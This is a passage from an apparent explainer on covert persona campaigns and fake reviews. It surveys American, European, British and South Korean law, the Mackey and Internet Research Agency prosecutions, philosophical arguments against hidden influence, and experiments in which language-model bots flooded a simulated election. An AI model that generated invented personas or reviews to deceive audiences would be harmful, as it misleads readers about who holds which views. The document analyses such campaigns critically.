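| Pays a real customer who stays silent about it | Probably deceptive, and a breach of the rule if she had to be positive | Probably a misleading omission | Unlawful in all circumstances if it is a review |
| Publishes fifty invented customers written by a language model | Breach of the review rule | Unlawful in all circumstances | Unlawful in all circumstances |

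Using a cartoon character to advertise sunscreen isn't deceptive in itself, because nobody believes the character has used it. The ad's claims about the sunscreen must still be true, just like claims on the bottle.

The aunt is also acceptable if, like Betty Crocker, she gives advice under the brand's name. When she reminds readers of the brand's blog to put on more sunscreen after swimming, they know the advice comes from the company. The risk begins when she writes that the sunscreen saved her from burning in Crete. The FTC's guides do not treat an obviously fictional scene, such as two unnamed shoppers discussing detergent in a commercial, as an endorsement. But a blog with family photographs and replies to readers is much less obviously fictional, and some readers may take the aunt for a real customer. The American rule prohibits testimonials from people who don't exist, and a European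 regulator could say that the company was posing as a consumer. The company can avoid most of this risk by stating prominently that she is a character.

The company isn't excused if the employee loves the sunscreen and uses it every day, because readers would give her opinion less weight if they knew who paid her salary. If a manager asked her for a review and did not tell her to disclose her job, the manager has broken the American rule. If she wrote a promotional post instead, the company is responsible for spreading it. If she were a junior employee who posted on her own initiative, the rule's disclosure requirements would probably not apply, though she should still mention her job under the FTC's guides. In the EU, anyone who acts on a trader's behalf counts as a trader, so the annex prohibits an employee from posting at the company's request and passing for an ordinary customer. The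 result is the same under British law.

The three systems differ most over the paid customer, who is a real person, has used the sunscreen and may be telling the truth. The American rule's disclosure requirements don't cover her because, as National Law Review points out, they apply only to insiders. If the company paid her on the condition that her review be positive, it broke the separate prohibition on buying favourable reviews, even if the condition was unstated. Otherwise the FTC would have to use its general test and argue that readers would have wanted to know about the payment. The EU's ban on false reviews does not clearly cover a truthful one, so a regulator there would probably rely on the company's failure to make its commercial purpose clear. In Britain, hiding the payment is enough to make the review unlawful.

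Using the fifty invented customers is unlawful everywhere, whether a language model or a person wrote them. When the FTC announced its rule, it gave AI-generated reviews as an example of reviews by people who don't exist. If a court counted each of the fifty as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $2.65 million. Proving that the sunscreen works would be no defence. The maker of the language model would face much less legal risk, at least in the United States, now that the FTC has cancelled its settlement with Rytr.

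## When does a persona campaign become a crime or a conspiracy?

A company that invents fifty customers to promote its sunscreen can expect a fine from a regulator, but its managers risk prison only if they break a criminal law. Persona campaigns usually involve several people working together in secret, which makes conspiracy an obvious charge to consider, but the legal meaning of the word is much narrower than the everyday one.

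### An agreement with an unlawful object

A criminal conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to pursue an unlawful goal. Prosecutors must prove that such an agreement existed and that the defendant knew its general nature and chose to join. Some conspiracy laws also require an overt act, which is a step one of the conspirators takes to carry out the plan. The step can be as ordinary as buying a phone, and the plan does not have to succeed.

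Secrecy and coordination are not crimes in themselves. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay secretly agreed to write the Federalist Papers under one name, but their aim was lawful. Ten friends who secretly run thirty accounts in praise of their mayor are astroturfing and probably breaking the platform's rules. They become conspirators only if they agree to do something unlawful, such as hiding campaign spending they have to report.

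### Ricky Vaughn and the text-to-vote memes

In 2014 Douglass Mackey, then 24, began posting on Twitter as "Ricky Vaughn", Charlie Sheen's character in the baseball film *Major League*. His profile picture showed the character in a red "Make America Great Again" cap. By September 2016 he had 51,000 followers and was posting hundreds of times a day, often for Donald Trump or against Hillary Clinton. Some of his posts were false, and some were insulting to women, minorities or immigrants. Prosecutors later accepted that almost all of them were lawful, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Mackey* (2025).

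Mackey belonged to private Twitter groups whose members discussed how to make their posts spread. On 26 September 2016, a member of one group, "Madman #2", shared a fake advertisement suggesting that Britons could vote on Brexit over social media, and asked whether the group could make one for Clinton. Mackey was still in the group but said he never saw the message. He had left by about 5 October, before the others began refining the idea.

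He remained in another group, the "War Room". On 29 October, its members posted two memes there about voting by tweet or text, and they posted ten related messages the next day. They worried that Trump's supporters might also believe the memes and stay at home, so they discussed saying that only Clinton's voters could use the service.

On 1 November Mackey posted an image telling Clinton's supporters that they could vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925. He posted a Spanish version just after midnight and also reposted a similar meme from a user named nia4_trump. About 5,000 people texted the number. Clinton's campaign had noticed the memes and contacted its text-message supplier, and roughly 98 per cent of those people got an automatic reply saying that the advertisement had no connection with the campaign. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had prevented anyone from voting.

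Prosecutors charged Mackey in January 2021 under Section 241, an 1870 law that makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to injure anyone in the exercise of a constitutional right. A person acting alone cannot violate it, whatever their intent. The jurors repeatedly told the judge that they could not agree, but they convicted Mackey on 31 March 2023. The judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

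### Why the appeals court ordered an acquittal

On 9 July 2025 three appeals judges overturned Mackey's conviction and told the trial court to acquit him. They accepted that there was evidence of an unlawful agreement among other members of the War Room, and that Mackey may have meant to trick voters. But they found that prosecutors had not proved he joined the agreement.

Mackey had posted nothing in the War Room during the two weeks before he posted his first meme. The group received more than 600 messages a day, and nobody could show that he had read the 12 relevant ones. He testified that he had muted the group. Prosecutors did not dispute that he had downloaded his two images from 4chan, a public message board where similar ones were already circulating. They had told the jury that his repost showed two War Room members working together, but one of the two, nia4_trump, had not yet joined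 the group.

The prosecutors' main insider witness was a War Room member who had pleaded guilty to the same offence and testified under his online name, "Microchip". He said the members had "kind of like a silent agreement" but no express one. He had never met Mackey, and there was no record of the two planning anything together online.

The judges compared the case with one from 1960 about suspected Mafia members who had gathered in Apalachin, New York, and then given the authorities innocent explanations. The court held then that each man might have decided on his own to lie. Likewise, Mackey might have found the memes and decided to post them on his own. If his posts had closely matched those in the War Room, that would have been some evidence of an agreement, but he ignored the group's advice to say that only Clinton's voters could text. His posts also carried his picture of a man in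 a Trump cap, which was unlikely to reassure a Clinton supporter.

Prosecutors also argued that Mackey shared the group's general purpose. The judges answered that this purpose, helping Trump, was lawful, and that agreeing to pursue it was not the same as agreeing to deceive voters.

The decision does not protect everyone who stays silent in a group chat. The judges wrote that if someone posts nothing while others plan a terrorist attack, then takes part in it, a jury might well infer that this person had joined the plot. Courts usually defer to juries about conspiracies because conspirators work in secret. The judges were less willing to rely on inference in Mackey's case because prosecutors had his tweets and private messages and did not claim that he had dealt with the others offline.

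### What remains undecided about voting lies

The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that Section 241 applies to a plan to trick people out of voting. It left open whether Mackey's trial belonged in the Eastern District of New York and did not rule on free speech. Prosecutors could therefore still charge members of a group if they can prove the members agreed to spread false voting instructions, and the defendants could raise objections on all three issues.

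Judge Nicholas Garaufis, who handled the case before trial, had allowed it to go ahead, reasoning that Mackey was being prosecuted for a conspiracy that injured voters and that false statements about how to vote have less protection than political argument. *United States v. Mackey*, a Harvard Law Review comment written before the reversal, objected that memes are nearly always partly unserious and that the jury should have considered whether these were satire. It warned that friends who made a tasteless election joke together could be prosecuted. That danger is real, but satire poorly describes the War Room's discussion, because one member suggested ways to make the claim "more believable".

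Mackey's alias would not have made him a criminal even if he had lost his appeal, because his false instructions would have been just as misleading under his own name.

### Deceiving federal agencies

No law barred foreigners from stirring up arguments among Americans, so when prosecutors indicted Russia's Internet Research Agency in February 2018, they charged its staff and funders with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Courts have long interpreted this offence to include obstructing a government agency's lawful work by deceit, even if the government loses no money. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or $500,000 for a company, according to the Congressional Research Service.

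The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Internet Research Agency LLC* sets out the theory. The agency's staff posed as Americans because they wanted Americans to trust them. But American law required three disclosures that would have revealed who they were:

- People who spend more than a set amount on advocating a candidate's election or defeat must report it to the Federal Election Commission.
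- Agents of foreign organisations who do political work in the United States must register with the Justice Department.
- Visa applicants must answer the State Department's questions truthfully.

Prosecutors alleged that the defendants agreed to obstruct all three agencies by failing to report or register and by lying on visa forms. They also alleged that the defendants hid the Russian origin of their internet traffic and destroyed evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one defendant wrote in September 2017 that "the FBI busted our activity" and that colleagues were covering their tracks.

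Most of the defendants were out of reach in Russia. But Concord Management and Consulting, a company that Yevgeniy Prigozhin controlled and allegedly used to fund the work, sent American lawyers to contest the charge. They argued that interfering in an election was not itself a crime, and that prosecutors had to show Concord knew the disclosure laws. They also called the conspiracy law too vague and said it should cover only schemes to take the government's money or property.

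Judge Dabney Friedrich of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected these arguments in *United States v. Concord Management & Consulting LLC* (2018). Prosecutors had to prove an agreement, an aim of obstructing a lawful government function, deceitful or dishonest means, and an overt act, but not that the defendants had broken any other law. Concord also raised free speech, and she replied that the charge concerned a course of deceptive conduct. The *Alvarez* ruling on lies about medals did not help Concord, because the Supreme Court had distinguished such lies from fraud.

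Prosecutors still had much to prove after the decision. Failing to tell an agency something is deceitful only if the law requires disclosure. The personas had mainly deceived private citizens, so prosecutors had to connect that deception to the agencies' work. They also had to show that Concord knew in general terms what information the agencies collected, and that it intended to obstruct them.

Friedrich illustrated the last requirement with an earlier case about wine. A seller had passed off cheap grapes as a more expensive variety, which meant the wineries that bought them would send false reports to a federal regulator. The conspiracy conviction failed because prosecutors had not shown that the seller meant to obstruct the regulator. Someone who runs a persona only to fool Facebook users could make a similar defence.

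In May 2019, Judge Friedrich of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a second opinion in *United States v. Concord Management & Consulting LLC*. She wrote that the goal of sowing discord "by itself, was not illegal", but that the alleged means were. She called the prosecutors' theory sound but "to some extent unprecedented", and ordered them to specify which disclosure rules the defendants had allegedly broken and what kinds of spending and activity had triggered those rules.

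Americans who run personas for an American sponsor have no foreign connection to disclose. The theory would apply to them if they agreed to hide something else the law required them to report, such as election spending, or to deceive an agency directly. The fake net neutrality comments come closer to direct deception of an agency than most persona campaigns do, because they were submitted to a federal agency.

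### How the case against Concord ended

The case against Concord never went before a jury. In August 2019, Concord Management and Consulting (2019) was still asking for details and pointed out that prosecutors had named only Prigozhin and one other person, a possible employee, in connection with the company. On 16 March 2020, the government asked to drop the charge against Concord and a sister company, Concord Catering.

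The government gave two reasons for moving to dismiss the case. The first was that a trial could not lead to meaningful punishment, because Concord was a Russian company with no presence in the United States. *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm* (Jurecic, 2020) quotes the motion as saying that continuing would serve "neither the interests of justice nor the nation's security". The second was that, after a decision about classified information, prosecutors could no longer use some of their evidence without revealing secrets.

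Meanwhile, Concord had benefited from a defendant's right to see the evidence. The government had handed over about four million documents, according to emptywheel's *How the Concord Management Prosecution Fell Apart* (2020). Prosecutors said some of the less sensitive material had turned up, apparently altered, in a disinformation campaign against investigations of Russian interference.

Some commentators suspected that William Barr, then attorney general, had sabotaged the case. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) thought practical problems were a better explanation, since it would make little sense to drop the charge against two companies for political reasons but keep it against Prigozhin. Friedrich dismissed the charge "with prejudice" (emptywheel, *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War Against DOJ*, 2020), so prosecutors could not bring it against the two companies again, but the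 charges against the other defendants remained. Friedrich's opinions are still the most detailed judicial treatment of the theory, but they come from a single trial judge, who had to assume that the allegations were true.

### When a persona becomes fraud or identity theft

The other seven counts against the Internet Research Agency's staff relied on much more familiar law. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. An operator who invents a sick child and collects donations for her treatment commits wire fraud, but using the same story to win votes for a health bill is not wire fraud, because a vote is not the voter's property.

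The agency's staff needed American bank and payment accounts to buy advertisements and pay for rallies. Prosecutors alleged that the staff opened accounts at a bank and at PayPal using real Americans' Social Security numbers and birth dates, and bought fake driving licences. They also allegedly charged American merchants and websites $25 to $50 for each promotional post on popular pages such as "Being Patriotic" and "Blacktivist".

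To commit aggravated identity theft, a defendant must knowingly use another real person's identifying details while committing certain other crimes, such as wire fraud or bank fraud. Opening a PayPal account for an entirely fictional person may be part of a fraud, but it is not aggravated identity theft.

The indictment identifies one victim only as T.W. The staff allegedly opened accounts with T.W.'s details on 2 August 2016 and, that day and the next, emailed activists in Florida under T.W.'s name to promote rallies for Trump. Prosecutors based an identity theft count on the use of the personal details and the financial fraud, but cited the emails only as steps in the conspiracy to defraud the government.

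### Foreign agents and hidden sponsors

The Foreign Agents Registration Act deals more directly with hidden sponsors. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, Congress passed it in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda, hoping that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would discourage it. People who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, party, company or other foreign principal must register and disclose the work, unless an exemption applies. Once registered, they may campaign as openly as anyone else. Failing to register is a crime only if it is wilful. A separate law, Section 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general.

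The Tenet Media case combined a hidden sponsor with an invented person. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. They alleged that the two had secretly channelled nearly $10 million to Tenet, a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. Some of the commentators had asked who was paying, and received a profile of a wealthy European investor named Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist. The commentators spoke under their own names, and prosecutors treated them in the indictment as having been deceived.

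The case of the African People's Socialist Party, a black liberation group based in Florida, did not depend on a persona. Prosecutors accused its chairman, Omali Yeshitela, and two colleagues of working for a Moscow man who had paid for some of their activities and reported to Russian intelligence. The defendants said they were expressing views they had held for decades. Their sincerity was not a complete defence, because the charge concerned whom they had agreed to work for. In September 2024 a jury acquitted the three of acting as unregistered agents of Russia but convicted them of conspiring to do so. The verdicts are compatible because people can agree to commit a crime without completing it. The judge sentenced them to probation.

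Cases like these became less likely in February 2025, when Pam Bondi, on her first day as attorney general, limited criminal charges under both laws to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". Her memorandum also closed the Foreign Influence Task Force and told the department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and guidance, as FARA.us' *Trump Revives FARA Enforcement 2025 Memo* shows. Inside Political Law's *Attorney General Issues Memorandum Regarding FARA Criminal Enforcement* (2025) contrasted this with the preceding years' emphasis on criminal cases.

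Spies usually take information out of a country, whereas influence operations put it in. King & Spalding's *Trump’s DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) pointed out that, read literally, the memorandum might therefore exclude influence operations from prosecution. But the memorandum sets policy on which cases to bring, and the registration duties still apply.

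Criminal enforcement was relatively quiet until 2026, when the Justice Department publicly reminded people that they could still face criminal and civil penalties, according to Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. In September, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026) discussed what the podcast called an unusual announcement from the department about the act. The reminder is not evidence that prosecutors have returned to cases like Tenet's. The charge they brought in November against a Russian national, Igor D'iu, fits Bondi's policy. He is accused of acting as an unregistered agent in a scheme to conduct surveillance and gather information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026).

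### Britain, the European Union and South Korea

Other countries have laws that can reach a persona campaign without proof of a conspiracy.

| Law | What it prohibits | Must a foreign sponsor be involved? | Can one person break it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Section 241 | Agreeing to injure people in the exercise of a right | No | No |
| US, conspiracy to defraud | Agreeing to obstruct a federal agency by deceit | No | No |
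| US, FARA | Doing political work for a foreign principal without registering | Yes | Yes |
| UK, foreign interference | Using deception, coercion or crime to interfere in public life for a foreign power | Yes | Yes |
| EU, political advertising | Running political advertisements without the required label | No | Yes |
| South Korea, obstruction of business | Disrupting a business by feeding false data or improper commands to a computer | No | Yes |

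Britain's National Security Act 2023 comes closest to making a foreign state's persona campaign a crime in itself. A person commits foreign interference by engaging in prohibited conduct for or to benefit a foreign power, intending to interfere in matters such as elections, legal proceedings or the exercise of basic rights. Recklessness can also be enough. Prohibited conduct includes misrepresenting one's identity or purpose, and presenting true information in a misleading way. A Russian operative who posed as a Manchester nurse to influence a British election could therefore break this law even if everything she posted about hospitals was accurate. The maximum sentence is 14 years. A British company that invented the same nurse without any link to a foreign power would not commit this offence.

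The European Union regulates payment for political messages. Since 10 October 2025, political advertisements there have had to carry a label that identifies the sponsor and the election or legislation concerned, with a notice giving details such as the amount paid. The regulation also bars sponsors from outside the EU from advertising in the three months before an election or referendum. Posts need a label if a party pays an agency to promote it through an invented pensioner, but not if a real pensioner is giving her own unpaid opinion. The penalties are mainly fines, which can reach 6 per cent of a sponsor's annual income or budget. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, but sponsors who hide behind personas have little reason to buy labelled advertisements anyway.

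South Korean courts used a law against disrupting businesses to imprison people for manipulating online comments. Kim Dong-won, a blogger who used the name "Druking", led a group that supported Moon Jae-in, who became president in 2017. The group used a program to click millions of times on reader comments under news articles, so that favoured comments rose to the top. By early 2018 the group had turned against Moon, and the scheme began to collapse when his party complained to the police about suspicious comments attacking his government.

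The courts convicted Kim of obstructing the business of the web portals that carried the articles, because his program had sent them false signals about what readers liked. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a three-year sentence for the comment manipulation. In 2021 it upheld a two-year sentence for an accomplice, Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor and close ally of Moon. The governor denied involvement, but the courts found that he had watched a demonstration of the program in 2016 and approved its use. American prosecutors had no comparable evidence that Mackey had even read the War Room's plans.

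## Can covert persuasion be wrong when it is lawful?

A British company with no foreign backer and nothing to sell can probably post about hospital funding as an invented Manchester nurse without breaking the law. But readers are as mistaken about her as they would be if a Russian operative had written her posts. Philosophers disagree about what makes this wrong, and sponsors of such campaigns have a reply to each explanation.

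### Could the sponsor defend it openly?

Sissela Bok, a philosopher who taught ethics at Harvard's medical school, published *Lying* in the late 1970s, after Watergate and the Vietnam War. She begins with a presumption against lying, because a lie changes people's choices without their agreement and exploits a trust that others maintain by telling the truth. WWURA's *Lying*, a review of the book, quotes her comparison of the liar to a free rider.

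Bok thinks some lies can overcome the presumption against lying. In her view, anyone considering a lie should first look for a truthful way to get the same result. If there isn't one, they should weigh the moral reasons for and against lying, then ask what a public of reasonable people would say, including people who might be lied to.

The company that invented fifty customers for its sunscreen could have avoided the deception by asking fifty real ones. It could argue that the sunscreen works and that inventing people is quicker, but shoppers would not accept this, since any seller could say it. A real nurse who criticises her hospital under a false name has a better defence, because readers want to know what happens in hospitals and might one day need the protection of a false name themselves.

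Under a related test that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795, a policy that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives a counterexample. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the mafiosi would hide, but this does not make the raid unjust. A sponsor could say that personas need secrecy for the same reason.

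However, the public can openly debate a general rule that lets police raid without warning, and has good reason to accept it because the raids protect the public. A rule that let sellers invent customers would let them deceive the same public whose consent they needed. Bok's question about what reasonable people would accept is therefore a better test than whether a plan would survive disclosure.

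Kant's test also favours the powerful, because a ruler whom nobody can resist can announce almost any policy, while rebels have to hide theirs. The Global Times could openly defend "public opinion guidance" partly because the Chinese state controlled most of the places where anyone might have objected. Bok's test avoids this problem in principle, but it relies on an imagined public, and a sponsor can easily imagine one that shares its views.

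Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who judged actions by their effect on overall happiness, rejected the demand for publicity altogether. He argued that a lie might be right if told in secret but wrong if told openly, because others would copy it. He added that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". On his view, a single persona that gave accurate vaccine advice and that nobody exposed might do only good.

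Sidgwick's argument leaves the decision to people who think they know better. The Pentagon's officers believed they had good reason to deceive Filipinos, and a secret order let them override the diplomats who disagreed. The argument also depends on the secret being kept, which no sponsor can guarantee.

### Influence that people cannot see

A persona can mislead people without telling them anything false about the subject under discussion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that online manipulation can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy, their ability to make decisions for reasons they recognise as their own.

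They define manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion offers people arguments or incentives, and coercion takes away their acceptable options, but in both cases people know what is happening and can take it into account. In one of their examples, a person plans an evening of drinking while agreeing that it is a bad idea. Friends who know that the person worries about gaining weight arrange to share articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. The person stays sober, which is the better decision, but would feel manipulated on discovering the plan. The Russian network that showed Americans authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev used much the same method.

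Susser and his co-authors argue that this definition does not cover all influence that is not fully explained, because people rely on reasonable assumptions. Governments that put photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets do not explain the psychology of disgust, but smokers can guess who put the photographs there and why. Smokers would be right to feel manipulated if the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to require the photographs so that smokers would turn to drink.

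By this standard, pen names are usually harmless because readers know that writers use them. Sock puppets are different because readers assume that two accounts agreeing with each other belong to two people.

Other philosophers object that manipulation can be obvious, as with a blatant guilt trip. One alternative is to define manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain result and does not care whether the other person has good reasons for it. The friends who shared accurate articles might be innocent on this definition. The Internet Research Agency would be guilty of manipulation, because its staff argued for both the left and the right and can hardly have cared whether either side's followers had good reasons.

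An attempt also counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it did. Susser and his colleagues therefore also assess manipulative practices, methods that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. By that standard, the Pentagon's accounts can be criticised even though hardly anyone responded to most of their posts.

### Ten reviews by one author

Sock puppets and invented customers mislead people about how much evidence they have. Suppose a shopper thinks a kettle is as likely to be good as bad, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 80 per cent of customers would praise a good kettle and 40 per cent would praise a bad one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, tells the shopper to multiply:

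new odds = old odds × (chance of this review if the kettle is good ÷ chance of it if the kettle is bad)

Praise from one customer doubles the odds, because 80 divided by 40 is 2. If ten customers praise the kettle independently, the odds double ten times and reach 1,024 to 1.

If one customer wrote all ten reviews under different names, the shopper has heard only one opinion. The other nine would have followed the first whether the kettle was good or bad, so they do not change the odds that it is good. Those odds are 2 to 1 at most, and probably less, since someone who reviews a kettle ten times may have a motive besides liking it. A seller would praise the kettle either way, so ten reviews by the seller leave the odds at 1 to 1.

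| Who wrote the ten reviews | Odds that the kettle is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent customers | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Three customers, and a seller using seven names | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| One customer using ten names | At most 2 to 1 | At most 67% |
| A seller using ten names | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If a seller posts ten reviews of its own kettle under different names, a shopper who takes them for independent reviews will be far more confident in the kettle than the evidence justifies, even if the kettle is excellent.

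Real customers are not fully independent either, because they read each other's reviews and follow fashions. The figure of 1,024 is therefore too high for most websites. Sensible shoppers allow for the influence customers have on each other, but they can't allow for coordination they can't see. Congress could see that the life insurers' cards were preprinted and discount them, but personas hide the fact that their messages have a single source.

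A sponsor may also defend an invented crowd by saying that the public support is real, but the crowd is still not evidence of that support. Suppose most people in a town support a new power plant but stay at home, and the electricity company hires actors to fill the council chamber. The councillors will then believe, correctly, that the plant is popular, but they will be right only by luck, because the actors would have come even if the whole town had opposed it.

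### What other people lose

Fake reviews also harm honest reviewers by making their reviews less convincing. Suppose shoppers learn that half the reviews on a website are fake, that fake reviews always praise the product, and that nobody can tell which reviews are fake. The chance that any one review praises a good kettle is now 90 per cent, and the chance that it praises a bad one is 70 per cent. Ten favourable reviews then raise the odds that a kettle is good to only about 12 to 1, even if all ten are real. Shoppers would need 28 favourable reviews to be as confident as ten made them before.

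In a lecture for MassINC, a Massachusetts policy institute, Bok compared this kind of damage to disease. She spoke of a "burden of deceit", borrowing from public health researchers, who add up the deaths and disabilities from many different causes. The comparison helps explain why the harm is easy to ignore, since one fake review does about as little measurable damage as one cigarette. It also weakens the excuse that a single campaign makes no difference, because every sponsor can say the same.

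Much of this burden falls on people who had no part in the deception, such as any sincere Chinese patriots whom other users accused of working for the government. A whistleblower who opens a new account without a photograph looks much like a newly created persona.

Alloing and colleagues cite research suggesting that people lose trust when they realise a campaign was astroturf. But before the campaign was exposed, they were already trusting a source that didn't deserve it and could not protect themselves from a deception they didn't know about, so a sponsor can't blame the damage on the investigators alone.

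The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a much broader claim about lost trust in The Atlantic in May 2023. His essay, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, compares AI systems that pass for human to counterfeit money and calls them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Dennett thought people could hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person. He expected trust to suffer enormously even if people learned to detect the fakes. He also feared that a distracted and frightened public would either accept policies that left it open to further manipulation or stop paying attention.

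Dennett wanted to outlaw both making "counterfeit people" and passing them along. He proposed watermarks, like the pattern that protects many banknotes from copying, with severe penalties for removing them. He also wanted companies to be liable for misuse of their products. Three years later, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for the same kind of law in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*.

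In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) doubts the comparison with money. He argues that counterfeiting mainly threatened rulers, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay their officials, and that forged money sometimes helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. He also thinks democracy has never depended on fully informed citizens, since parties, the press and consumer groups make up for much of what individuals do not know.

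Schliesser worries most that governments will overreact. If they try to keep out every fake person, they may create a surveillance society, which would damage trust in another way. People who need pseudonyms would probably suffer first. This objection applies more to Dennett's remedy than to his diagnosis, and Schliesser himself wants governments to start drafting careful laws.

In a comment under Schliesser's essay, Tim Worstall pointed out that some counterfeit coins were made of cheap metal and cheated whoever accepted them, while others contained the proper metal but were struck without the king's permission, which mainly cost the king his fee. A citizen who publishes a sincere opinion under a pseudonym is like someone who makes the second kind of coin. Jenn Abrams, a persona that Russian authors wrote by hand, was closer to the first kind.

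### The marketing profession's own rules

Marketers have a commercial reason to care about trust. WOMMA (2007), the Word of Mouth Marketing Association, told the FTC that its members prized recommendations between consumers and that these would stop working if people no longer believed them. Its ethics code requires three kinds of honesty:

- **Relationship:** people who recommend a product must disclose any tie to the company behind it.
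- **Opinion:** they must say only what they believe, and a marketer must not ask them to recommend something they have never tried.
- **Identity:** nobody may invent people to praise a product or to disparage a competitor's.

WOMMA said that hiding a relationship between endorser and advertiser was "never justified", and that exposure hurt honest marketers as well as guilty ones. *Word of Mouth Ethics*, a trade newsletter, said more bluntly that marketers should "never impersonate consumers".

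The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) applies similar standards to politics. Its code tells members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent, and PRSA lists letter-writing campaigns to legislators on behalf of undisclosed interests as improper. *Engaging in the Use of Deceptive Practices While Representing Front Groups* (PRSA, 2004) calls helping front groups with hidden sponsors malpractice, "even if such activities are lawful". Its hypothetical examples include a gun control group called the National Association for School Safety and a business coalition against environmental laws called Sustainable Earth. Members therefore cannot use the merits of a cause to excuse a hidden sponsor.

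These codes have little force. PRSA's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession* acknowledges that a volunteer organisation has limited power to enforce its rules, and Edelman employees wrote blogs for Wal-Mart while the firm was a member of WOMMA. The codes are still evidence against a sponsor's claim that everyone in the business considers hidden sponsorship normal.

Alloing and colleagues use one scale for the sponsor's openness, which they call "sincerity", and another for the public's "authenticity". These scales partly match the profession's three kinds of honesty. Separating sincerity from authenticity helps to assign blame. The citizens who joined Friends of Glass were authentic supporters, but the glass industry and its agency were insincere.

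By this definition of sincerity, John Mackey was insincere because he hid that he ran Whole Foods, even though he sincerely admired the company in the ordinary sense. His admiration would satisfy the marketers' rule on opinion, but hiding his role would break their rule on relationship. Employees whose company presses them to praise it may give their real names and identify their employer, yet still break the rule on opinion if they do not believe what they say.

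### Which excuses work?

Fear of retaliation excuses writers who hide their names, and American courts protect anonymous political writing partly for that reason, but it seldom excuses hiding the sponsor. A hospital worker who writes for a trade union, for example, can say that a union pays her without telling her employer who she is. The case is harder when the sponsor is in danger. If a group of exiles pays for articles in a dictatorship, even a vague disclosure might lead the police to the writers, and reasonable readers might accept secrecy. But even the exiles don't need to pose as many people, because one false name hides a writer as well as fifty would.

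Sponsors also say that an argument stands on its merits, whoever makes it. This is a good defence of hiding a name when readers can check the reasoning themselves. It is a weaker defence of hiding a sponsor, because the sponsor chooses which facts to mention or omit. Knowing who paid helps readers with limited time decide what to check. The defence fails completely for an invented crowd, which influences people only because they believe that its members exist and made up their own minds.

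The excuse that rivals do the same deserves some sympathy, since an honest hotel may lose guests to competitors that buy praise. But if it responds with fake reviews, it deceives travellers, who have done it no harm. The fakes also do not cancel out, because a traveller who reads ten invented reviews of each hotel learns nothing about either. PRSA's code points to a better response, which is to help expose the deception.

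A good cause can sometimes justify hidden influence. Susser and his colleagues accept that people may manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim, though they still count the manipulation as a harm the rescuers must weigh. University of Zurich researchers who posted on Reddit as invented people also appealed to the social value of their work. But few persona campaigns are emergencies. Most run for weeks or months, so their sponsors have time to look for real people who agree with them, and sponsors of good causes should find such people more easily than most sponsors.

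## What have experiments shown that language models can add?

Running a persona campaign involves writing posts, translating them into the audience's language, keeping each persona in character, answering replies, and coordinating the accounts. Russia's Internet Research Agency paid hundreds of people to do this work. Researchers have since tested how much of it a language model can do, mostly one task at a time, in surveys or simulations.

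### Writing more, in more languages

Language models can produce posts in bulk. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which 108 teams of students from Australian universities built bots to sway a fictional presidential election. The voters were 4,000 simulated citizens, run by language models, on a social network built for the competition. The teams' bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60 per cent of everything on the site.

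Each team posted about 2,300 times a day. Ludmila Savchuk's quota at the Internet Research Agency was at most 215 posts and comments a shift, so a student team wrote about as much as 11 employees. But the students had an easier job, because the organisers let each team run up to 40 bots and nobody was trying to remove them. Most teams focused on posting in volume because the scoring rewarded engagement. In a survey afterwards, half the respondents said building a bot was easy, but only 83 students replied and most participants had technical backgrounds.

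The posts also have to influence people. Goldstein and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-3, a model from 2020. They showed Americans either real foreign propaganda articles or articles that GPT-3 had written to make the same points. The GPT-3 articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, and when a person helped improve or select the GPT-3 articles, some were just as persuasive. Later models write far better than GPT-3, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

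The evidence on translation is less direct. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which models did substantially worse in African languages than in English. These evaluations measured general language ability, not whether native speakers would believe a persona was one of them. A model may write grammatical sentences and still get local customs or history wrong, which could expose a persona as fake. But the shortage of data that weakens models in these languages also makes automated moderation less reliable, so their speakers are not necessarily safer.

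### Staying in character

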